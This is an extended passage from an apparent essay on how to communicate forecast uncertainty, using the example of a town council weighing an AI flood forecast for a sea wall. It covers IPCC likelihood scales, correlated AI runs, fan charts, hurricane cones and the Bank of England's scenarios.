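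*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. For "very likely", 19% of estimates matched the IPCC's definition when people had only the table to consult, and 37% matched when the sentence gave the numbers beside the word. The share rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely", from 38% to 48% for "likely" and from 37% to 43% for "unlikely". Including the numbers also made people's interpretations of the words more similar across countries.

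This is strong evidence for putting numbers in the sentence rather than in a table at the back. Even with the numbers there, most estimates fell outside the IPCC's definition. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that some people may have been unable to keep their own views of the climate out of their answers. Likewise, a resident of the town who has seen waves cross the promenade may take any forecast to mean a higher probability than it states.

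Budescu would also change the definitions to fit how people already use the words. Ranges drawn from Americans' everyday usage matched about 40% of the estimates by British and Australian readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of that gain may arise because Budescu's method widens the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and wider ranges take in more estimates.

### What experts make of the two scales

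The people who write IPCC reports don't use the scales consistently either. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities phrases such as "likely, with high confidence" stood for (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). Half of the ranges given for that phrase fell within the official 66–100%, but only 18% did for "likely, with medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42% with high confidence to 20% with medium confidence.

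When given "medium confidence", experts mistakenly moved both ends of their range towards 50%, as if lower confidence made the probability itself less extreme. The guidance treats confidence and probability as separate. Kause and colleagues also make a mistake, giving "very likely" as 66–100%, which is the range for "likely".

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the guidance tells authors to describe both without rating confidence, but only 12% of experts declined to give a confidence level. About 81% of physical scientists reported following the guidance always or very often, compared with about half of engineers and social scientists, though only 16 physical scientists answered. One expert asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The complaint is fair, because some disagreements are about how to look at a question, and a probability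 can't settle them.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examined the special reports that the IPCC published between its main assessments. IPCC authors used uncertainty terms more often than before, but in interviews they disagreed about what the terms meant. According to Kause and colleagues, some told Janzwood that confidence and likelihood were interchangeable. Others treated confidence as a separate judgment of how good the probability estimate was. An AI forecaster that learned the scales from IPCC reports would learn this confusion too, so its designer should write out the definitions and test whether the model follows them.

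### What confidence adds to a probability

Philosophers disagree about this too, partly because the likelihoods aren't all of the same kind. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) shows that the IPCC combines classical and Bayesian statistics. A classical 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated uses. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. Estimates of the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019 were 0.89–1.17°C in a Bayesian study, 0.92–1.30°C in a classical one and 0.94–1.22°C in a third. The IPCC chose a range that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

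Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, judged by the best method available. Such a score lets authors compare studies, but its practical meaning is harder to judge. The AI forecaster's 37.4% is easier to use because it is meant as a degree of belief, so residents can multiply it by the cost of a flood.

A strict Bayesian might say that a confidence rating is then redundant, because any doubts about the evidence should already have affected the probability. On this view, a resident who must vote tonight compares 37.4% with a threshold and gets the same answer whether the figure rests on good evidence or bad.

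Another view, which Kause and colleagues attribute to Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, is that a wider range deserves more confidence because it is more likely to contain the true value. The council might then have low confidence in "35–40%" but medium confidence in "20–60%". A cautious resident could ask for a range that deserves high confidence and check whether the wall is worthwhile at every value in it.

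The Bayesian is right about a vote with no further discussion. But the town is holding a public meeting, and confidence affects how much people should change their minds when they hear something new. If the AI's forecast is well founded, the harbour master's estimate of 60% should hardly move the swimmer from 37.4%. If it is poorly founded, she might reasonably give the two estimates equal weight and arrive at 48.7%, which is past the 45% threshold at which she changes sides. Giving the harbour master just over a third of the weight would be enough to reach that threshold. Without a confidence level, she can't tell which response is sensible.

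### Telling people that the evidence is weak

Medical reviewers rate evidence with a system called GRADE. According to the IPCC background paper, they typically consider risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. These headings are more specific than "limited evidence", and they suit an AI forecaster well. Evidence is indirect if it answers a slightly different question. For example, an AI's record on three-month forecasts is only indirect evidence of how reliable its forecast for 2040 is. An AI's equivalent of publication bias is that it finds only what somebody has put online, so it misses most of what the harbour master knows.

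In two experiments with 2,140 Americans, Claudia Schneider, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues tested whether such ratings put people off (*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, 2021). Participants saw a graphic about how far eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, and others that it was low. People who read "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective, and in one experiment they were also less willing to wear it. People who read "high" responded much like those who read nothing about quality.

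The second result matters more for the leaflet because residents will probably treat the forecast as well founded if the council leaves out the rating. The leaflet would then mislead them even though every number in it is correct.

A "low confidence" rating may make a flood seem less likely, which would favour the people who don't want a wall. The experiments give some reason to expect this, since a low rating changed how effective people thought eye protection was. The leaflet should therefore add that, because the evidence is weak, the true chance could be higher or lower than the figure given.

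### Can an AI rate its own forecast?

The IPCC's background paper lists assigning confidence and likelihood ratings among the things AI cannot do. It argues that gradual improvement won't remove these limits because they come from how the systems work. The IPCC hasn't endorsed the paper. The paper's claim about likelihood is hard to reconcile with systems that match superforecasters on short-range questions. The claim about confidence is better supported, given how badly models chose certainty phrases in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' tests.

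A designer should have the system judge evidence and agreement separately, with a source for each judgement, rather than just ask it for a confidence level. A person who knows the subject can then check the judgements. The confidence level follows from them, so residents can dispute the reasons for it. Developers can also check the levels against past forecasts. If high-confidence forecasts didn't change less than others when new evidence arrived, the label is uninformative.

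### Why twenty runs count as about one

The town's twenty runs span two of the IPCC's likelihood categories, so a leaflet based on some of them would have called the event "unlikely". Agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that the model is right, so the forecaster should not use the spread as the measure of agreement or raise the confidence level whenever the runs cluster tightly.

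Runs share a model, a search tool and most of their sources, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let a run's error be the gap between its forecast and the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. If a single run's error has variance σ², and any two runs' errors correlate at r, then the average of n runs has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With unrelated errors, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of runs. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent runs:

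n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The town's twenty runs count as twenty independent runs if r is 0, but only as 20/16.2, or about 1.2, if r is 0.8. With r at 0.8, adding more runs hardly helps, because even a million would count as no more than 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The spread between runs shows only the part of the error that they don't share. In the town's case, that part has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If r is 0.8, it makes up a fifth of the variance, so the shared part has a standard deviation of about 18 points. Averaging twenty runs cuts the 9 points to 2 but doesn't reduce the 18, so the median can be very stable and still be badly wrong.

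The 0.8 is an assumption, and r is hard to measure. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, Alur and colleagues' Brier scores for single runs (0.1182) and for the mean of ten (0.1140) imply a correlation of about 0.96 between the runs' errors. But the shared outcome inflates this figure, as it did in Spiro's comparison, so the correlation that matters for the town is lower by an unknown amount.

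### When a different model adds information

By the same formula, two equally accurate models whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.33 forecasters, more than any number of runs of one model if the runs' errors correlate at 0.8. Adding a second model therefore helps more than running the first another twenty times, provided the two models' errors really do differ.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether AI models forecast better after reading one another's forecasts. In groups of three, the models forecast separately, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own. Some groups had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while others had three copies of the same model. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the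 probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

When all three members had the same background information, discussion improved the mixed groups' score from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = 0.017), or about 4%. When each member had different information, the gain was similar, from 0.475 to 0.453, but chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.18). Groups of copies scored slightly worse after discussion, though not significantly. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may share the same errors, so reading each other's forecasts gives them no new perspective, but they didn't measure this.

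The result fits the formula but is fragile, because the researchers ran four main tests without correcting for multiple tests, and the simplest correction would raise the lowest p-value to about 0.07. Even before any discussion, the mixed groups scored 0.475 and 0.501, compared with 0.517 and 0.525 for the copies. Those gaps are larger than the gains from discussion, so taking the median of different models may be more useful than making them debate.

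The study also can't show whether models pool facts well, because the background information didn't significantly improve their forecasts. A designer would most like to know what happens when only one model finds a survey of the north end. Murphy's WorldAtlas example suggests that a single overlooked fact can be worth more than the average, but the other models' forecasts could just as easily outweigh the forecast of the model that found it.

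Before counting a second model as further agreement, the system should check whether the two models made different mistakes on past questions and are using different sources for this one. Three models that read the same sea-level study provide one line of evidence, as do ten news articles about that study. An engineer who inspects the north end adds a different kind of evidence, which none of the models could have produced.

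### A confidence statement for the town

The council's forecast depends on several things that deserve different ratings, so the system should rate them separately before it rates the whole:

| Part of the forecast | Evidence | Agreement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sea level | Robust: ninety years of measurements | High | State as fact |
| Speed of the rise to 2040 | Medium: several published estimates | Low | Low confidence |
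| State of the north end | Limited: one resident's report, no survey | Low | Describe only |
| Chance of water topping the defence | Medium | Low | Low confidence |

The good tide record doesn't raise the overall rating, because the forecast also depends on the two weaker parts. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should give a probability for an event only when they have at least high confidence in it, so strict authors might leave it out here. In practice the IPCC is more flexible. Dethier quotes its 2013 report, which describes a very large warming as "very unlikely" with only medium confidence.

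The council should depart from the strict rule too, because residents who don't get a number will guess one, as Fischhoff warned. But the rating has to appear next to the number, since a low rating on another page will not stop anyone from treating 40% as solid. The leaflet could add:

> We have low confidence in the 40% figure. The town has good records of past sea levels, but experts disagree about how fast the sea will rise, and we found no survey of the north end of the defence, which one resident says is sinking. The figure comes from one AI system, which has no track record of forecasting fourteen years ahead, and running it twenty times doesn't make up for this. Better evidence could move the figure up or down, so low confidence doesn't mean that a flood is unlikely. A survey of the north end would help most.

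The engineer should check the last sentence, because a better estimate of sea-level rise might be more useful than a survey. If surveyors inspect the north end and find it sound, the forecast may stay close to 40%. The council should still publish the result and reconsider the rating, because the inspection would give residents better reason to rely on that number.

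## Showing the spread: fan charts and other pictures

The council's leaflet now gives a figure, a range and a rating of the evidence, but not how high the water might come. That uncertainty, unlike the disagreement between the twenty runs, is a spread of heights in centimetres, which a picture can show. Readers can also use the picture to answer questions that nobody asked the AI forecaster, such as how much a slightly higher defence would help.

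Forecasters usually show uncertainty with a fan chart, a graph of a forecast over time with shaded bands that show the range of outcomes at stated probabilities. The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts this way in February 1996.

### Building and reading a fan

Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), in *The Inflation Report projections*, describe the chart that the fan chart replaced. It had a central line inside a shaded area, which extended above and below the line by the average size of past forecast errors. Inflation should have landed inside the area just over half the time, but readers often took the edges for upper and lower limits. They also made too much of small changes in the line.

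To make a fan chart, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee decides the most likely value, how uncertain it is, and whether the outcome is more likely to fall above or below it. The Bank's staff turn these judgements into a probability curve for each date. In the original version, the darkest band covered 10% of the probability around the peak of the curve, with its edges set where the curve was equally high. Staff then added paler bands in pairs, one on each side, with each pair covering another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. In any vertical slice through the fan, darker shading therefore marks values where the probability curve is higher.

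The Bank leaves the last 10% of the probability unshaded. Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, point out that people who analyse the fans commonly ignore this and treat the fan as a complete probability distribution. The Bank has said how often an outcome should fall outside the fan, but not how far outside it might be.

By 2024, the Bank of England based the width of its fan charts on its own forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020, according to a review the economist Ben Bernanke wrote for the Bank. The committee rarely changed the width and more often used its judgement to make the fan lopsided.

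### The town's water level

Suppose the forecaster's bell curve for the highest water level before 2040 has a mean of 312 cm and a standard deviation of 25 cm. The present defence is 320 cm high, which is (320 − 312)/25 = 0.32 standard deviations above the mean, and 37.4% of the curve lies above that height. The central 30% band runs from about 302 to 322 cm. The 90% band is 312 ± 1.645 × 25, or about 271 to 353 cm.

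Residents can now see that adding 10 cm to the defence would cut the chance of water topping it to 24%, adding 20 cm to 13%, and adding 30 cm to 6%. They couldn't work this out from the leaflet's "about 40%", and it bears directly on an option that the council's original question left out.

The white space above the fan matters more to a coastal town than to most readers of inflation forecasts, because the worst floods lie there. The chart shows nothing above 353 cm, but there is a 5% chance that the water rises higher, which accounts for about 13% of the futures in which it tops the defence.

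The council's fan chart should also plot the highest level reached so far, which never falls, so that its slice at 2040 shows the 37.4% chance of exceeding 320 cm by then. A fan of each year's highest level would hide that risk. Spread evenly over fourteen independent years, 37.4% becomes about 3.3% a year. A 90% band leaves a 5% chance above its top edge, so that edge would stay below 320 cm every year, and residents would see the whole fan safely below the defence.

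### What skew does

When the committee thinks the risks are unbalanced, the Bank uses a "two-piece normal" curve, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of a wider or narrower one at a shared peak. If the left curve has standard deviation σ₁ and the right curve σ₂, the chance of exceeding any level above the peak is 2σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂) times the chance under an ordinary bell curve with the same peak and standard deviation σ₂.

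If the town's peak stays at 312 cm but the spread is 20 cm below it and 30 cm above, the overall standard deviation barely changes. The chance of water topping the defence, however, becomes 1.2 × 39.5%, or 47%, which is past the swimmer's 45% threshold. The average level rises to 320 cm, the height of the defence, although the line down the middle of the fan hasn't moved. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, criticised the Bank on similar grounds, because its central line showed the most likely value, which understates average inflation when the risks are on the upside.

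Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argues that past errors and surveys can give a fan a realistic width, but that there is no convincing way to work out how skewed it should be. An AI forecaster that skews its fan towards higher water is making a judgement that could change votes, so it should give the reason and also state the chance without the skew.

### What people see in a fan

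McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper from July, tested whether people understand fans and what happens when the forecast turns out wrong. In part I, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff and financial journalists, each looked at five inflation forecasts for invented economies. The forecasts came in six formats, and correct answers earned money. The results for the public were:

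| Format | What it showed | Ease of reading (1–7) | Found the most likely value | Gave the right probability for a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | A line | 5.2 | 80% | 0% |
| Fan chart | 70% and 90% bands | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Range | 99% band | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Box and whisker | 50% box, 99% whiskers | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | A dial with a probability for each zone | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |
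| Dot plot | Nine forecasters' most likely values | 4.2 | 78% | Under 1% |

A point forecast contains no information about its uncertainty. In this experiment, half the participants from the public correctly said they couldn't tell how uncertain it was, but the other half saw little uncertainty in it. Some households may well see little uncertainty in a bare "37.4%" too, though the experiment didn't test forecasts in that form.

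Fan charts raised correct readings of range probabilities by 50 percentage points compared with a single line, but nobody could work out a probability from the line. Half of the public still got the answer wrong with a fan, as did about a fifth of the experts. McMahon and colleagues rank the fan first overall because people could use it and found it fairly easy. The speedometer scored slightly higher on accuracy with the public, but people found it the hardest to read.

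The dot plot results are a reason to be cautious about showing residents the twenty runs. The dots marked the values that nine forecasters thought most likely, so they showed how much the forecasters disagreed rather than the spread of outcomes. Over three-quarters of the public still gave a specific probability when they saw the dot plot, as they did with the point forecast. If the council printed twenty dots between 22% and 55%, many residents would probably read them as twenty possible futures.

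### After a forecast goes wrong

In Part II, about 800 people each went through two simulated economies, giving 1,598 observations. In each, they saw twelve years of inflation and predicted the next three. The central bank then gave its forecast, as a line in one economy and a fan in the other, and people could revise their predictions. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which missed the forecast by a randomly assigned amount, and revised again. Finally they saw an updated forecast.

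The share of people whose prediction for the last year was within half a percentage point of the central bank's rose from 65% to 90% when they saw the forecast, dropped back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

People who saw a fan chart were at first slightly further from the central bank's forecast, by 0.03 percentage points. After the forecast missed, the fan made no significant difference on average across all misses. It did help after what McMahon and colleagues call "unlucky" misses, which moved inflation away from the level the bank had forecast for the last year. People who had seen a fan then stayed closer to the bank's forecast by 0.05 points, or by 0.12 if the unlucky miss was large and 0.25 if it was large and upward. The difference was no longer significant once the updated forecast appeared.

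McMahon and colleagues describe the fan as insurance because it slightly reduces the forecaster's influence now but protects their credibility after a bad miss. The result for large upward misses is the most reliable. When the researchers used only each person's first economy, so that nobody had already seen the other format, that effect was still 0.15 points, while the effects of the other unlucky misses were too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment measured how closely people followed the central bank, not whether they trusted it, so the claim about credibility is an inference.

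A town's aim isn't to get residents to follow the forecaster. In the experiment, the central bank's forecasts were the best possible by design, so people who stopped following them were making a mistake. But a resident who stops following an AI forecast after a surprising storm may have learned something. Keeping people's confidence after a miss matters more for a system that publishes every month than for one that informs a single vote.

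Part II also asked people for bounds that would "almost certainly" contain the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than the one that contained the middle half of past inflation. Fans covering 90% widened people's ranges by about a tenth of that past range, while fans covering 70% had no clear effect at this stage. The payments may have caused some of the overconfidence, because narrower ranges earned more if they were right. The effect of the 90% fans is still a reason to draw the wider band.

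Britton and colleagues hoped in 1998 that fan charts would get people talking about the risks and so add to a wider debate about economic policy. McMahon and colleagues didn't test discussion or scenarios, so their results don't show whether fan charts had that effect.

### Cones, dots and moving pictures

American forecasters draw a hurricane's likely path as a cone that widens with time. The storm's centre should stay inside the cone two-thirds of the time. A former head of the forecasting unit told Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* that "the cone is designed to fail one third of the time". But in a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, reported by the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, nearly half thought the cone showed every path the storm might take.

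The cone also shows only the likely path of the storm's centre, so dangerous conditions can reach well outside it. PreventionWeb gives the example of Hurricane Ian, which killed at least 161 people in 2022. Its surge flooded places far to the right of the cone. NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty*, a review from the US weather and ocean agency, records that a version without the central line became the default in 2009. Removing the line gives people one less thing to fixate on, but the cone still has a hard edge, which people mistake for a limit.

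Another approach is to draw individual outcomes without a boundary. *Dynamic Ensembles Versus Cones of Uncertainty* (Witt, Clegg and colleagues, 2020) compared the cone with an animation of many possible paths. Participants decided whether to evacuate towns at different distances from the most likely path. Those who saw the animation gave more consideration to evacuating towns further out. That may help if people treat the edge of a cone as the edge of the danger, but some of those distant towns may have been safe enough to stay in.

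An animation for the town could show one possible high-water mark at a time, with water crossing the defence in 37.4% of frames on average. If the frames were random, about one in five viewers who watched ten of them would see two floods or fewer, and might reasonably conclude that the risk was about half its real size. Shuffling a fixed set of frames with the right proportion of floods would prevent this for anyone who watches the whole set.

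A quantile dotplot does the same job on paper. It divides the probability into equal shares and draws a dot for each. Ten dots for the town, each worth 10%, would sit at 271, 286, 295, 302, 309, 315, 322, 329, 338 and 353 cm. Four of them are above the 320 cm line, so a resident can get "about 40%" by counting, without knowing what a band or a standard deviation is. Ten dots work better here than twenty because they match the figure in the text. Twenty would put seven above the line, or 35%, with an eighth just below it, and residents might confuse them with the twenty runs.

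These dots stand for outcomes, unlike the forecasters' dots that McMahon and colleagues tested, so the poor result in that test isn't evidence against using these dots. But that result does mean that the caption has to explain what a dot represents.

### How well calibrated the Bank's fans were

People can read a fan chart correctly and still be misled if its bands are the wrong width. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, compared the Bank's early fans with what happened. Two years ahead, 18 of 22 outcomes for inflation and 15 of 21 for economic growth fell in the central half of the fan, where only about half should have. If the bands had been the right width and the 22 inflation forecasts had been independent, 18 or more outcomes would fall there only about 0.2% of the time. But neighbouring forecasts covered mostly the same months, so the evidence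 is weaker than that. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* also found that the Bank's fans widened too quickly.

The short-range growth fans seemed to have the opposite fault. Elder and colleagues attributed this mainly to statisticians' repeated revisions of the growth figures after the Bank had made its forecasts. Anyone who scores an AI forecaster on official data will have to decide which version of the data to use.

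Later tests had mixed results. Mitchell and Weale examined two-year growth fans for 2005 to 2020 and found that the share of outcomes outside the bands differed from the intended 10% by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans passed all three of its tests across different horizons. The growth fans were well calibrated in the near term but failed two of the three tests.

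The inflation fans could do so well despite a large miss in 2022 because a fan that covers 90% of outcomes should miss one time in ten, and good calibration puts no limit on the size of a miss. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) says that inflation peaked at 11.1% late that year, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. For people planning a sea defence, the size of a miss could be all that matters.

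Basing the width on past errors also makes a fan slow to adapt. After a calm decade, the Bank's inflation fan in 2005 was just over half as wide as in 1998. The town has no past errors for fourteen-year forecasts, so the width will have to come from the tide gauge's history of extreme levels and from published estimates of sea-level rise. The caption should state these sources.

### Choosing a picture

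An AI forecaster that can produce charts could choose one like this:

1. Work out what people need to read from the picture. For a single chance, such as water topping the present defence, print the number with a ten-dot plot. For comparing several heights or following a quantity over the years, draw a fan.
2. Plot the quantity that matters to the decision. For the town, that is the highest level so far, with the defence drawn across the chart as a line.
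3. Take the width from past errors at the same range. If there are none, say what the width is based on.
4. Cover at least 90%, let the colour fade out at the edges, and print the chance of going further, such as "1 in 20 above 353 cm".
5. Keep the fan symmetrical unless there is a specific reason for skew. If there is one, state it, and give the chance both with and without the skew.
6. Don't plot separate runs on the same chart as outcomes. Describe their disagreement in words.
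7. Use animation only on a screen, with a balanced set of frames and a still picture beside it.
8. Ask a few residents whether the water could go above the top of the fan. If they say no, redraw it.

### What a single distribution hides

Suppose again that the sea is equally likely to rise fast or slowly, and that water has a 50% chance of topping the defence if the rise is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. If the water level has a standard deviation of 25 cm in each case, its mean is 320 cm in the fast case and about 303 cm in the slow one. Combining the two gives a distribution with a mean of 312 cm and a standard deviation of 26 cm, and its fan would look just like the council's. A study of sea-level rise could settle which case the town is in, but no study would help if the same spread came entirely from chance variation in future storms. The fan looks the same either way, so it can't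 help residents decide whether to pay for the study.

A fan chart also cannot show how good the evidence behind it is, though a caption can. A caption is not enough for the split between the fast and slow cases, because blending them into one fan hides the assumption that people disagree about. The BIS, an international institution that serves central banks, describes fans as a way to show general uncertainty and scenarios as a way to show specific risks. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bank of England has given scenarios a larger role since Bernanke's review.

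## Setting out several futures: scenarios with and without probabilities

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Unlike the council's fan chart, scenarios can show a slow and a fast rise in sea level separately, so residents can see which assumption leads to which result. They suit deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. But readers given several futures without probabilities tend to assign their own, and whoever picks the futures has a lot of influence over those probabilities.

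### From a decision to a few futures

Scenario planning starts with a decision, because the decision determines which futures are worth describing. The coast could change in many ways by 2040, but only some of those changes affect whether people should vote for a £30m wall. Planners list the forces that could change how well each option turns out, then separate what is settled from what is uncertain. Past sea-level rise is settled, so it belongs in every scenario for the town. The speed of future rise and the state of the north end are uncertain and could change votes, so the scenarios should differ on those.

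Next, planners build a few futures, each with parts that are consistent with one another. A future in which the sea rises fast but high tides stay at the same level would be inconsistent. Planners then test every option against every future to find options that do tolerably well in all of them. They also look for early signs of which future is developing. The town's tide gauge would provide some of those signs.

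The oil company Shell made the method famous. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work in the early 1970s, described it in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. The team's first scenarios varied obvious uncertainties and did not help managers make decisions. The team then studied the governments that controlled the oil and concluded that some would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, and so would have a reason to hold back production. Most managers still expected a steady supply of cheap oil. The team wrote a scenario for that future too, and showed that it would require three extremely unlikely developments at once.

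Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and Wack believed that Shell adapted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such a rise. Wack designed the scenarios himself, though, and we can't test how Shell would have done without them. Still, the "three miracles" scenario is worth copying. An AI forecaster could take the future that most residents assume, in which the present defence is good enough, and list what has to go right for it to happen.

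### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Scenarios can reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students usually gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Most people's ranges start out too narrow, as they did in McMahon and colleagues' inflation experiment, so widening them is generally an improvement.

A vivid story also makes the event in it seem likelier. Before the American election of 1976, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, which raised their estimates of that candidate's chances. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that added detail can make a story more believable even though it makes the event less likely. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another estimated the chance of an earthquake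 in California that caused such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause, so the second event can't be more probable than the first, but its average estimate was 3.1%, against 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

Adding more scenarios doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for Canada and Japan. The experts found something plausible in each branch and raised its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were more prone to this. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could also worsen people's forecasts of product demand.

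These experiments tested individuals, and their scenarios didn't come from an AI, so they can't settle how a town would react. They do suggest that the scenarios should be about equally long and vivid, and that if they have probabilities, the system should check that these add up to 100%.

### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not tell how seriously to take 5.8°C. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, other people would make up their own.

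Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave the scenarios equal weight, combined them with uncertainty about the climate, and calculated a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C. Equal weighting still involves a judgment, because the range depends on which scenarios somebody chose to write. It also doesn't make every result equally likely, just as two fair dice total 7 more often than 12.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, and the twenty-first century can't be repeated. They added that emissions depend on people's choices, including how people respond to the scenarios. If experts assigned probabilities to those choices, they argued, guesses would seem more authoritative than they are, and people would dismiss the uncertainty.

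Schneider's argument is stronger on how people use scenarios, because an expert's rough probabilities are usually a better starting point than a reader's unexamined ones. But Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that giving a probability for a choice can discourage the people who are supposed to make it. For the sea wall, this suggests giving probabilities for how fast the sea will rise, which the residents can't control, but not for whether the town will maintain its defence, because that is their decision.

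### A worst case that people took for a forecast

Four greenhouse gas pathways that researchers published in 2011 show how readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast when it has no probability attached. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, but many later studies and news reports called it "business as usual". Readers therefore took damage estimates based on it as a forecast of what would happen if governments did nothing more.

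Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use of RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020 and wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. The pathway assumed that coal use would increase about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas the policies then in place pointed to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended it the same year because its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of actual emissions. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pathways had hardly diverged by 2020.

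RCP8.5 can still be useful as a stress test, and lower emissions could also produce high warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. The mistake was to treat the scenario as the expected outcome. This seems a clear case of what Schneider feared, although a probability assigned in 2011 might also have become outdated as solar power became cheap.

The town's residents could be confused in the same way if its engineer labelled the fast rise "high emissions". In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, the central estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under very low and very high emissions differ by only about 5 cm. Residents would argue about emissions when the difference between the scenarios before 2040 depends mostly on other factors.

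### The Bank of England tries scenarios

The main recent test of scenarios in public communication comes from economics. In his 2024 review for the Bank of England, Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts. The main complaint was that the Monetary Policy Committee adjusted the width and skew of the fans with little basis in data, which gave "a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted each fan separately, even though a change in the risks to inflation should also change the risks to unemployment. Journalists and investors told Bernanke that the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

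Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish scenarios alongside its central forecast. Several Bank watchers still objected in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of essays edited by David Aikman and Richard Barwell. Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing a few is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Barwell argued that scenarios can illustrate the risks but can't identify the average outcome, on which policy should depend. Aikman asked how anyone could hold the committee to account. People can check a fan chart's calibration over many years, but they have no equivalent check for a set of scenarios.

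Kate Barker, another former member, was more sympathetic to scenarios. They can separate the uncertainties that a fan chart lumps together. But she expected the Bank to face awkward questions whenever it stopped using a scenario.

The committee began modestly in September 2024 by outlining three ways in which inflation might fade. Robinson reports in *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message* that two newspapers then interviewed the governor, Andrew Bailey, and neither clearly mentioned the scenarios. One emphasised that rate cuts could be "a bit more aggressive" and the other that they would be gradual. The pound fell after the first interview. If national newspapers leave out the conditions attached to a governor's remarks, a local paper will probably leave them out when it reports on a council leaflet.

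A year later the Bank published an upside and a downside scenario that implied almost the same interest rates as its central projection. Robinson reports in *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios* that Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, called this "the narcissism of small differences". Bean and the economist Michael McMahon wanted a materially different scenario, such as a recession. Scenarios that all imply the same action may reassure people but give them little to discuss.

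In April 2026, with war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank went further than Bernanke had advised. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and designated none of them as central:

| Scenario | Peak oil price per barrel | Knock-on effects on wages and prices | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $108, then a quick fall | None | Just over 3.5% |
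| B | $108, then a slower fall | Modest | Just over 3.5% |
| C | $130, and high for longer | Strong | Over 6% |

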